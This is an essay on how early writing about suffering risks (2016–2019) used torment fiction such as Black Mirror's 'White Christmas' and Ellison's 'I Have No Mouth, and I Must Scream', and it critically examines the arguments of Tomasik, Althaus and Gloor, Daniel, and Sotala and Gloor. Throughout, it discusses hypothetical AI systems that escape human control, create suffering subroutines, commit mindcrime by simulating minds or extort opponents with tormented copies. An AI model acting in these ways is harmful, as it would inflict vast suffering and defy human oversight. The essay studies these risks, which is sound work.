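# Torment fiction in the early writing on suffering risks, 2016 to 2019

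## The term "s-risk" and the texts that introduced it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The term comes from a small circle of writers around the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which was then based in Berlin and was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. Most of their scenarios depend on technology that does not yet exist, such as spacecraft for settling other star systems or computers that run minds able to feel pain.

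Between 2016 and 2019 some of these writers illustrated the idea with fiction. They cited an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a copied human mind endures solitary confinement inside a computer, and Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a machine named AM tortures the last human survivors. Such stories, which centre on prolonged, inescapable suffering inflicted by machines or inside them, can be called torment fiction. The early texts give little evidence that the concept grew out of these stories. An essay had described the main scenarios by 2011 without citing any torment fiction.

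### Fates worse than extinction

S-risk began as an amendment to an older term. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk, or x-risk, as the risk of an event that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks along two dimensions. Scope is how many people an event affects, and severity is how badly it affects them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, fill in the grid like this:

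| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | A global hellscape |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Bostrom's 2013 chart already had a column for "hellish" severity but listed no concrete outcome in it, which left extinction as the worst case by default. Sotala and Gloor seriously considered the outcomes that would belong in that column.

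Sotala and Gloor begin their case for it with individuals. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They concede that these answers are predictions rather than reports of experience, so they also cite people who have chosen euthanasia in countries that allow it.

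Unlike one patient, a civilisation has no single opinion on whether its life is worth living, so Sotala and Gloor count each predominantly happy life as +1, each predominantly unhappy life as −1 and each life that never starts as 0. If the unhappy outnumber the happy, the total is negative, which is worse than the zero an empty universe would score. They call this a net suffering outcome, or a pan-generational net suffering outcome if the total over everyone who will ever live is negative. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a very large population lives in hellish conditions, and the suffering of that fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history, though the total can still be positive.

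This last condition is easy to meet if space can support enough minds. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one mind in a billion around one such star lived in torment and the rest did well, 10¹⁶ minds would be in torment, roughly a hundred thousand times the number of humans ever born.

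Max Daniel, then at FRI, used the same two dimensions in a 2017 talk, *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*. He described s-risks as more severe than extinction, because they involve intense involuntary suffering where extinction leaves nothing, and wider in scope, because they affect a significant part of the universe.

Whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk is less settled than Daniel's title suggests. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the article that brought the term into use, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They count this as an s-risk, but it is hardly an existential catastrophe, since there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and nearly all of humanity's potential survives. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) gives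 an example of a future that is both, in which an AI wipes out humanity and then runs huge numbers of simulations containing sentient beings.

The disagreement is about what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition. Both sides will see an s-risk in a universe one-quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness. Those who think no future with so much suffering could be humanity at its best will also see an x-risk, while those who think this one could be will not.

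### Tomasik's scenarios of 2011

Brian Tomasik described such futures well before the abbreviation existed. His essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) describes four ways that colonising space could multiply suffering, and he kept revising it until July 2019.

One of Tomasik's categories is the spread of wild animals. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with Earth's wildlife, or send out capsules to seed life across the galaxy. Tomasik thinks this would be a disaster because most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. Another category is sentient simulations. A civilisation with astronomical computing power might re-run evolution on many kinds of planet to learn how common aliens are, or simulate battles in fine detail to plan a war, and the simulated creatures might feel what happens to them. A third is suffering subroutines, which are components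 of a larger computer system that can themselves suffer because they work enough like the pain mechanisms in a brain. The last is "black swans", the cases nobody has thought of.

The suffering in these scenarios is a by-product of gardening, science, planning or computation, and whoever causes it is indifferent or ignorant. Later writers called such cases incidental s-risks and distinguished them from agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni credits the division to Tobias Baumann, another early writer on the subject, who also included natural s-risks, which arise without any agent's intervention. Tomasik's essay is almost entirely about incidental s-risks. Torment fiction is mostly about agential ones, so the stories that writers later used did not illustrate the scenarios they had started from.

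Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate doesn't count happiness, and it is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. Tomasik supported it by going through ways colonisation might reduce suffering and giving an opposing consideration for each. For instance, humans might send missions to relieve the suffering of alien wildlife, but nobody has found any, while Earth's animals do exist and could spread. Life on a planet's surface also captures only a tiny share of its star's energy. A civilisation that used the rest could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would increase unless very few of them suffered.

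The essay's only formal argument addresses the obvious objection that aliens might colonise the region if humans do not, and might behave worse. Tomasik supposes that colonisation under humane values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by random aliens causes 1. But people with humane values may lose control of Earth's expansion to a rogue AI or to competitive pressure. If that happens half the time and the result is then as bad as with aliens, the expected suffering from Earth's expansion is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Expansion from Earth then causes less expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive exceeds 75 per cent. Tomasik finds such confidence hard to justify, but he invented the inputs for illustration and acknowledges that others could reverse the answer.

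Tomasik concluded that people who care most about suffering should bargain with those who want to settle space, because the latter will probably get their way. He proposed supporting or at least tolerating the expansion in return for safeguards. He thought an open fight would probably fail and would also give the reduction of suffering a bad name.

### FRI and suffering-focused ethics

FRI published Tomasik's essay and most of what followed, which came from a small group of people. Althaus and Gloor wrote the 2016 article, Daniel gave the talk, and Kaj Sotala was Gloor's co-author in 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala was an associate researcher at FRI and had previously worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Baumann worked in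 close contact with FRI but was not on its staff. LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk*, an early reference entry, names FRI as the only organisation in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) focused mainly on preventing s-risks. After FRI changed its name in 2020, editors replaced the old name with the new one in a sister entry, *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*.

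Suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, guided much of FRI's work. Milder views in this family give suffering more weight. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two people, one who would accept an extra case of kidney stones in the world in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and a more suffering-focused one who would refuse. Stricter views give some forms of suffering lexical priority, so that no quantity of other goods can make up for an increase in them. A related position, known as the Asymmetry, holds that it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one.

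Sotala and Gloor collect the intuitions that draw people towards such views. Many people think it matters more to help a million people who are in pain now than to create ten million happy people. Many also feel that no number of minor pains is worse than torture. A less familiar idea, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, pleasure feels good because it removes thirst, boredom, worry and the craving for more pleasure. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to create happy beings for their own sake.

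A person doesn't have to hold these views to think an s-risk is bad. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, would also rather avoid a galaxy with torment in it. But the classical utilitarian might accept the torment if it were necessary for a much larger amount of happiness, while on stricter suffering-focused views no amount of happiness would justify it. Philosophers are still working on that trade-off. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one may increase the risk of the other.

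### The article of September 2016

Althaus and Gloor named the worry and argued that reducing s-risks should be a priority, but they did not claim to have invented the idea. In their first footnote they write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term". The qualifier "essentially" is accurate, because Tomasik's essay supplied the longer phrase in its title but does not contain "s-risk" or "suffering risk". Althaus and Gloor date the essay to 2013, while later bibliographies give 2015 or 2019, depending on the revision, so the idea can look several years newer than it is. In the same footnote they mention a rival label, "hyper-existential catastrophe", which they credit to Bostrom.

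They begin by arguing against treating survival as success. Preventing extinction, they write, amounts to buying lottery tickets over all the futures in which humanity survives. A few tickets are utopias, others hold great happiness along with serious suffering, and the worst hold suffering without precedent. Whether to buy depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering that a person expects from the future, and on the person's exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who expects a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but would need a thousand in compensation, should want to improve the futures in which humanity survives rather than buy more tickets.

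Althaus and Gloor thought the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering was above one, and plausibly well above it, provided that extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They disputed much higher figures, such as the million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation. They argued that such figures don't account enough for ignorance, and that psychological biases inflate them, because people avoid thinking about horrible possibilities, overrate good news about the future and find it more cheering to work for utopia than against hell.

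Althaus and Gloor respond to the charge that their scenarios are speculative by saying that their prediction is disjunctive, so it comes true if any one of many scenarios does. If ten independent routes to astronomical suffering each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one came about would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The logic is sound, and people do tend to underestimate probabilities of this sort. But the result depends on the probability of each route, which Althaus and Gloor do not estimate. If each had a chance of one in a million, the chance for all ten together would be about one in a hundred thousand. The routes are also not fully independent, since several require that an AI with no concern for suffering first take control of a great many resources.

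In a footnote, they raise the further difficulty that an indifferent AI might create happy subroutines by accident as easily as suffering ones. They answer that the bad accidents still outweigh the good for anyone who gives suffering even a little extra weight. They add that human ideas of value are complex and only a small range of outcomes satisfies them, so matter arranged without regard to those ideas is more likely to produce strong suffering than anything people would highly value. The first answer works only for people who already give suffering extra weight. The second is an intuition about the space of possible minds, which nobody has counted.

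Avoiding the worst futures may require fewer things to go right than achieving a wonderful one, so Althaus and Gloor recommend "worst-case AI safety", research on preventing the worst AI failures. Few people were doing this work in 2016, which made an extra researcher more valuable. Like Tomasik, they urge cooperation with people whose first concern is human survival. The article's only reference to fiction is a seven-word parenthesis comparing some of the better futures to the city in Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas".

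### A definition that changed

The article's definition of s-risks has changed since 2016. Quotations from its first years show that it originally defined them as events that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor used nearly the same words in 2017 but added that the suffering must be severe, and the LessWrong Wiki also copied the definition. The current version describes events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" it means significant relative to expected future suffering, and it counts only suffering that people's actions could affect.

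The new definition is probably later than August 2019, the date the page gives for its last edit. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reports that CLR repeated the old definition in December 2019 and noted that it might soon change. A bibliography entry for the 2019 version, Althaus and Gloor (2019), in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, includes an abstract that still has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the present page has the newer phrase. The present page also uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which the organisation took only in 2020. The writers who cited *Black Mirror* and Ellison were therefore working with the early definition.

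Gloor later explained the change in a comment on the *Venn diagrams* post. Under the early wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, since enough headaches would exceed all the suffering there has been on Earth. Critics found this off-putting because it seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the utopia. It also made s-risks look trivial, since even a person devoted to reducing suffering would have more urgent things to do than prevent those headaches. Sotala and Gloor's word "severe" excludes the headaches, but a tiny tormented minority in an enormous happy population still passes the old threshold.

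The new wording solves that problem but is less clear. The early threshold was a fixed quantity, however hard to measure, while the new one depends on how much suffering is expected otherwise. The same catastrophe can therefore be an s-risk for an optimist, who expects little, but not for a pessimist. Both versions set a threshold for total suffering, and neither requires cruelty, machines or a culprit.

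### Which texts cited which stories

By the end of 2017 the concept had a small literature. Besides the works already named, it included Gloor's 2016 paper on fail-safe measures, which are ways of making sure that an AI that escapes control at least does not cause vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor reprinted material from it in their paper a year later. Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, written in November 2016, made the broader case for working on AI. It introduces emulations, which are minds copied from human brains and run on computers, without using a story, drawing instead on technical studies by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom and on the work of the economist Robin Hanson. Baumann's introduction to the subject, which followed in August 2017 on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, argued that such futures may seem far-fetched but their probability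 is not negligible.

The table sets out the fiction in four of the founding texts.

| Text | Date | Fiction cited | Where it stands | Its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 2011, revised to 2019 | None | – | – |
| Althaus and Gloor | September 2016 | Le Guin, "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" | Body, in a parenthesis | Likens good futures that still contain serious suffering to a known story |
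| Daniel | 2017 | *Black Mirror*, the copied mind of Greta | Opening | Gives one vivid case for the audience to multiply |
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | Le Guin, "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" | Body | Shows the intuition that nothing makes up for torture |
| | | *Westworld* | Body | Pictures slaves whom sadists can hurt, heal and hurt again |
| | | Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Footnote | Depicts endless torture |
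| | | Ryding, "Yes, Jolonah, There Is A Hell" | Same footnote | Depicts endless torture |
| | | *Black Mirror*, "White Christmas" | Same footnote | Depicts a killer's punishment lasting thousands of years |
| | | Gentle, "Human Waste" | Footnote | Gives another picture beside *Westworld* |
| | | Yudkowsky, "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Footnote | Pictures a utopia with a flaw in it |

That makes nine citations of seven works, and seven of the nine citations come from a single paper. Not all the works are torment fiction. No machine causes the suffering in Omelas, and Sotala and Gloor remark that Yudkowsky's flawed utopia does not seem to contain enormous suffering. That leaves at most five works, four of which appear in Sotala and Gloor's footnotes. AM's story appears there once, as one of three examples in a note, although many people now connect the machine with s-risks.

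A count like this can mislead about influence, because a story's position also matters. Daniel told his one story at the start of an introductory talk, so every listener heard it before hearing a definition. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper puts its torment stories in footnotes, which a reader could skip. Those stories also all belong to one scenario, in which people use advanced technology to be cruel. The paper has a section on suffering subroutines, which Tomasik had described in 2011, but no story about them.

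## An enslaved emulation: the Black Mirror example of 2017

Daniel gave his 2017 talk at EA Global Boston, a conference for effective altruists, and aimed it at people who were new to s-risks. In the written version, *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) asks his audience to imagine that people can upload human minds into virtual environments and run them on small devices. One of these devices, white and egg-shaped, holds a woman named Greta. A man named Matt, whose job is to persuade such uploads to serve as virtual butlers, wants her to run her owner's smart home. Greta refuses. To break her will, Matt speeds up time for her, so she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

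The story comes from "White Christmas", a special episode of *Black Mirror* that Charlie Brooker wrote and Channel 4 broadcast in December 2014. Daniel's summary leaves out some details. The copy's owner is the living Greta, who paid to have her own mind copied because the copy would know exactly how she likes her toast. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, Matt first makes the copy experience three weeks alone in an empty white room, then six months when she still refuses to work. A review from the week after the broadcast, Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014), describes Matt's manner as "gentle yet firm" and puts his own wait at about a minute. When he comes back, the copy is desperate for something to do and takes the job.

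### Speed, copies and the scale of suffering

Daniel gives no exact speed for the copy of Greta's mind, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming how long Matt waits while the copy experiences six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. The copy runs about three million times as fast as a human brain if he waits five seconds, and about 260,000 times as fast if he waits a minute.

The philosopher Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons. That makes Greta's speed less absurd than it sounds. But an emulation might need a great many circuit operations to reproduce one event in a neuron, in which case a whole mind would run much more slowly than the signal speeds suggest.

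Software is also easy to copy. A million copies of Greta, each running three million times as fast as a brain, would together experience three trillion years of solitary confinement in one calendar year. That is about as long as all human experience to date, if the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far lived for thirty years on average. The early definition of an s-risk also includes animal suffering, so it requires far more suffering than this, but more copies or more years could make up the difference.

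With a fixed amount of hardware, running minds faster leaves less capacity for running more copies. Running one mind a million times faster takes about as much computation as running a million copies at normal speed. The total amount of experience therefore depends on how much computing power goes into such minds and for how long, which is why the energy of other stars matters so much in these scenarios.

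All this assumes that six months compressed into five seconds is as bad as an ordinary six months. Tomasik (2011) had raised this question on a forum six years before Daniel's talk. His post, *Sentience and clock speed*, quoted a puzzle about an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. If the emulation runs a thousand times as fast as a brain, four years on the court's calendar are four thousand years for the prisoner. Pablo Stafforini replied that for someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, the speed of the computation doesn't matter, because the same program contains the same quantity of pain when it runs in less time. Tomasik agreed, reasoning that if an algorithm for happiness takes twenty steps, running those steps counts equally at any speed. On this view, Greta suffers six months' worth whether Matt waits five seconds or half a year.

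Mogensen disagrees, arguing that nobody has explained what a feeling of duration is in a way that makes it matter for welfare. One theory is that time seems slow when a person's thoughts run fast compared with events outside, as some drivers report of a crash. But a pain is no worse merely because the person thinks faster while it lasts. Another theory is that experience comes in separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that time seems slower when each second contains more of them. The extra moments could make a pain worse by filling gaps that would otherwise be painless, but only up to a limit. If each painful moment lasts *x* and each gap lasts *y*, filling every gap multiplies the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*. If the gaps are as long as the moments, the pain can at most double. Greta's suffering could be multiplied by three million only if painful moments took up just a three-millionth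 of an ordinary pain.

Many people resist this because of cases much like Greta's. Mogensen's example is a computer that replays the complete brain activity of a woman named Simone, once in under an hour and once over decades. Each replay feels the same from the inside, so it seems both lives must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Mogensen replies that calling the two lives indistinguishable requires matching up their moments, and that matching them by subjective time already assumes subjective time is what counts. Mogensen admits to having no proof that a better theory of felt duration is impossible.

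If Mogensen is right, Greta's confinement counts morally as five seconds long. It could still be very bad, because the argument holds the intensity of the pain fixed, and isolation may well become harder to bear as it goes on. But the three-million-fold multiplier would disappear. Copying would still matter, since on either view a million minds suffering side by side for a year are a million times as bad as one. The scale of an s-risk would then depend on the number of minds and the calendar time they run for, and many slow minds would be worse than a few fast ones on the same hardware.

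### From one story to a class of futures

After telling the story, Daniel remarks that it is "virtually certain it won't happen", because no scenario that people imagine now is likely to come about in precisely that form. He put this more mildly when he gave the talk. In the transcript of *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, he calls the scenario "quite unlikely". He is concerned with a broad class of futures that resemble Greta's case in relevant ways or are worse. He asks the audience to picture her confinement lasting for the rest of her life and happening to a large population of emulations across the universe.

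A class of futures is at least as probable as any one future in it, so Daniel can dismiss the episode as a forecast and still worry about the class. But he then needs some other reason to think that the class is likely. His reason is that it depends on two technologies, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, which people worried about human extinction already take seriously. He concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. (He also warns against trusting a first impression of absurdity, and denies that he is offering a version of Pascal's wager.)

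This conclusion is hard to assess without numbers, and Daniel gives none. Suppose a superintelligent AI has escaped human control. An s-risk follows only if software can suffer, the AI has some use for software that suffers, and the AI creates enough of it. If each condition has a one-in-two chance once the earlier ones hold, astronomical suffering is one-eighth as likely as the loss of control. Some people would call that "not much more unlikely", but if each chance is one in ten, the ratio falls to one in a thousand.

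Daniel sets out an argument that he considers flawed: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The first premise fails because it leaves out how probable a risk is, how easily people can reduce it and how many are already trying. Greta's story makes the severity of s-risks vivid but doesn't help readers judge these other factors.

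### Evil intent, accident and conflict

Daniel expects some listeners to object that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that somebody would have to aim for it. He partly agrees, since he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build an AI whose final goal is to create suffering, or that humans will intentionally create large numbers of suffering AIs. But he regards evil intent as only "a tiny part" of the worry, because he finds two other routes to such an outcome more plausible.

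One way such suffering could arise is by accident. The first artificial minds able to suffer might be "voiceless", more like animals than people and unable to tell anyone what they feel. Their makers could then create them in very large numbers without noticing the harm. An AI could also cause suffering while pursuing an unrelated goal. Daniel uses the standard example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Like the civilisations in Tomasik's essay, it might run sentient simulations for research or create suffering subroutines, such as worker programs that learn from pain. Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for the harm an AI does to sentient minds it simulates.

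The other route is conflict. When several agents compete for the same resources, each may use harmful tactics to avoid losing, and all can end up worse off, even if they all dislike suffering. Daniel points out that countries rarely go to war because they value bloodshed.

In the written version, Daniel then returns to Matt, who he says "wasn't evil" in the sense of valuing Greta's suffering for its own sake. Matt only wanted her to obey her owner. Daniel adds that the story "wasn't an s-risk", because one person's confinement is far from cosmic in scale, but he thinks it illustrates the importance of artificial sentience and how someone without evil intent can cause severe suffering.

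The transcript of the talk contains neither the return to Matt nor these two lessons. Its examples of conflict are wars. People in the room therefore heard Greta's story as an example of something terrible that might happen on a larger scale, without Daniel's explanation of why Matt's motive mattered.

### What Greta's case supports

Daniel's claim that severe suffering needs no malice is sound and doesn't depend on the episode. Factory farming, which he also mentions, is a real example on an enormous scale. Greta's case is less helpful on artificial sentience, because Brooker wrote the copy as conscious. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes*, an essay on the technology in the episode, considers whether the copy might be a program with no feelings that only fakes distress. It concludes that she must be sentient within the story, since she is a copy of a sentient woman. Whether such a copy would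 feel anything in reality is the point in dispute.

When someone in the audience asked why an uploaded brain should matter, Daniel described replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The first chip surely doesn't make the person less sentient, and it is hard to name a later one that would. The argument has some force, but it resembles the puzzle about taking grains from a heap. Nobody can name the grain whose removal ends the heap, yet at some point the heap is gone. The argument also works best for copies of brains, and a paperclip maximiser's worker programs would not be copies of anyone. Greta has a human face, voice and memories, so her suffering seems much more certain than that of most of the minds Daniel was worried about.

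She is a poor example of the accident route for the same reason. Her suffering is no secret. Sci-fi Interfaces considers whether the company could be hiding the truth by keeping the copies from communicating directly with customers. The essay argues that, with thousands of copies in use, one would eventually get a message out through its choice of songs or in Morse code. The police in the final scene clearly know what the copies are. People in this world must therefore know that the copies suffer, and they excuse it by telling themselves that "it's just code".

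Unlike the voiceless minds Daniel describes, which suffer because nobody notices, Greta can plead in plain English, but nobody with power over her cares. Better ways of detecting pain in software would help those minds but not her. Daniel also suggests persuading future decision-makers to care about artificial beings, which would do more for her.

Daniel uses the emulation to illustrate conflict, but she and Matt are hardly rivals. Matt controls everything in her world, including its clock, and all she can withhold is her labour. Some people also benefit, because the company makes a sale and the customer gets the service she bought. The episode still shows how one agent can use suffering as leverage over another. A closer match for an s-risk would be the AI that Sotala and Gloor describe, which creates huge numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent who cares about them.

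The story has more in common with factory farming than with war. A company causes suffering to make a product, customers prefer not to think about it, and the victims can't fight back. In answer to another audience question, Daniel described a similar future in which several groups might control advanced AI, use it for economic ends and create a great deal of suffering because they didn't care enough about the consequences.

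Business may not need the suffering, however. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that ordinary software can store a preference for toast as a temperature and a time. The copy doesn't sleep, so the company has presumably removed her need for sleep, and it could have removed her need for stimulation as well. A competitor could then sell the same service without torturing anyone. Someone at the talk similarly asked Daniel why a superintelligence would make minds that suffer when it could make minds that feel nothing. He answered that current AI systems often learn by trial and error from signals about how well they are doing, and that later, more sentient systems might still learn this way. He did not think current systems suffered much. This is a possible reason for suffering to persist, but a system could learn from such signals without feeling them as pain.

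Because Matt acts without malice, it can also be easy to miss that he causes the suffering on purpose. He isolates Greta only because isolation hurts. Under the division that later writers adopted, her case is therefore closer to agential suffering than to incidental suffering, even though nobody in it is a sadist. Preventing accidental suffering depends largely on finding out which systems can suffer, whereas preventing coercion requires making sure that nobody gains by it.

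The episode is also misleading about scale, because it shows one operator working on one victim. If Matt spent a minute on each copy, he could break about 120,000 of them in a working year. An automated system could break far more, but that might be unnecessary, because once one copy obeys, a company can duplicate the obedient version and skip the solitary confinement. In the story, the company can't do this across its whole market, because each customer wants a copy of her own mind. Multiplying Greta's case by many orders of magnitude therefore requires both easy copying and some reason to put each new mind through the same ordeal, or to keep the copies in miserable servitude afterwards.

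### The killer in the same episode

Sotala and Gloor used a different part of "White Christmas" in their paper, which their journal received in August 2017. The episode ends with Joe Potter, who has killed his former fiancée's father. The police make a copy of Joe's mind, and Matt gets a confession out of it. An officer then sets the copy's clock to run at a thousand years a minute and leaves the copy alone in a simulated cabin, where the same Christmas song plays over and over.

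Sotala and Gloor cite this punishment in a footnote to a passage on cruelty. They worry that a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. As evidence that people can want this, they mention Roman gladiator fights, in which some fighters were convicts, and the widespread feeling today that criminals should suffer. They treat the episode as an example of suffering inflicted as punishment, whereas Daniel, in the same year, used it as an example of suffering without evil intent.

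The two uses are compatible, because they concern different characters. Sotala and Gloor list Daniel among the people who gave them feedback, though neither text records whether he discussed the episode with them. Comparing Joe with Greta raises a difficulty for Daniel's view that evil intent is only a tiny part of the problem. Matt stops when Greta gives in, because he has what he wanted. Joe's copy has already confessed, so the officers have nothing more to get from him and no reason to stop.

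The difference in the amount of suffering is enormous. Sotala and Gloor describe Joe's punishment as lasting thousands of years, but at a thousand years a minute that takes only a few minutes. If the officers leave the copy running for two days, it goes through about 2.9 million years. If a million people owned copies, and one of them punished a copy in this way while all the others stopped after six months, as Matt did, the single punisher would account for about 85 per cent of the total time in solitary confinement. This calculation relies on a scriptwriter's numbers and leaves out the servitude that follows for copies like Greta. It still shows that malice is a small part of the problem only if malicious people are rare enough to offset how much more suffering each of them might cause.

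It is not clear that the officers, who turn up a dial and go home for Christmas, are especially cruel. Reactor observes that Matt has more sympathy for a living client than for either of the copies, which he treats as disposable, and the officers seem to share that attitude. Retribution may explain why they chose Joe's copy, but they might not have left a living prisoner in the cabin for even a year.

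## A machine that hates: Ellison's AM and the place it was given

The footnote in which Sotala and Gloor cite Joe's punishment starts with Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which appeared in the magazine *IF* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award, a major science fiction prize, the following year. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to run a third world war. The American machine becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone on Earth except five people. It calls itself AM and keeps the five alive for 109 years to torment them. AM can extend their lives but can't bring back the dead, so two of the captives free the others by killing them. Only one man, Ted, survives. AM changes his body so that he can neither speak nor kill himself, and distorts his sense of time.

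AM torments five people because it hates the species that gave it an immense mind and no freedom. *The Pain of Thinking at Light Speed*, an academic essay on the story, treats AM as a victim too, because it thinks almost instantly but can act only as fast as matter moves. On this reading, the story contains both kinds of suffering that s-risk writers later separated, since AM torments people on purpose and its makers, who wanted a weapon, created a tormented mind by accident. Tomasik and Daniel worried about something closer to the accident, but Sotala and Gloor used the story as an example of deliberate torture.

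### A footnote on human cruelty

Section 4 of Sotala and Gloor's paper covers suffering that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent, and section 5 covers suffering that a badly designed one could cause. Ellison's story appears in section 4.3, on "cruelty-enabling technologies", where humans do the harm, though a reader who knows the story would expect to find it in section 5.

The footnote belongs to the clause about torturing criminals indefinitely. It cites Ellison by surname and year, along with a story by Ryding from the Orion's Arm website, includes a warning that both contain very disturbing imagery, and then mentions "White Christmas". It doesn't mention that Ellison's torturer is a computer. Ellison's story is there because its victims can't die and so can be tortured indefinitely.

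That part of the paper also cites evidence about people. One of the two Columbine school shooters wrote at length about wanting to torture others, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punished members for "impure thoughts" with rituals that amounted to torture. Sotala and Gloor accept that active sadism may be rare today. They also report West's argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", and will stop once a kinder method is cheaper, as they might give up factory farming if meat grown from cells cost less. That is a reasonable hope for Greta's owners, but not for AM or a human sadist, who want the suffering itself and would have no use for a cheaper substitute.

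The same sentence and its notes also cite *Westworld* and Mary Gentle's "Human Waste", both as examples of sadists keeping slaves. Sotala and Gloor cite no story for the scenario with the most victims, in which huge online games have sentient computer-controlled characters. Players already kill thousands of non-sentient characters in the course of a game. If a billion people each killed a thousand sentient ones, a trillion minds would die, about ten times the number of humans who have ever lived.

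### Three ways an AI could cause suffering

Section 5 has three categories: suffering subroutines, mindcrime and flawed realisation. Sotala and Gloor don't cite Ellison under any of them, and the reasons they give for each category explain why.

An AI might create suffering subroutines because pain is an effective way to guide behaviour. Evolution gave pain to a wide range of animals for this purpose, so it may also be the simplest way. An AI that builds worker robots or smaller programs might give them pain if that made them work most efficiently. These workers might also have few pleasures to offset the pain. Sotala and Gloor cite Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear makes an animal run, while positive ones such as joy encourage play, which builds an individual's skills and resources. An AI that fully controlled its workers would have a use for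 the specific responses, but it might have none for workers that built up their own resources.

Even an AI with good aims could cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a classical utilitarian superintelligence that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If robots that suffer were ready sooner than robots that don't, it might send the ones that suffer.

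The likelihood of this depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, few subroutines will suffer. In the 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala also pointed to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it. If minds in general can work like that, an AI could get the benefits of pain without the suffering. Sotala finds this plausible but admits he has no rigorous argument for it. Even if it is possible, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer a design that avoids suffering unless that design was also more efficient.

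An AI could commit mindcrime while studying human psychology, by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them in various situations, and deleting them afterwards. It might also re-run evolution, as in Tomasik's essay, or use simulated minds for extortion. An AI could also enable mindcrime just by being permissive, if its makers told it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. If one in a million of the eight billion owners were a sadist, there would be 8,000 such places.

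In flawed realisation, an AI has mostly human values, but some flaw drastically changes the result. Sotala and Gloor give the example of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to such ideas, or might pick up the human taste for cruelty and come to glorify suffering. Here Sotala and Gloor cite the only fiction in section 5, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2", which they describe as not very painful. They use this mild story to illustrate harm by AI, but use Ellison's story about a murderous AI to illustrate human cruelty.

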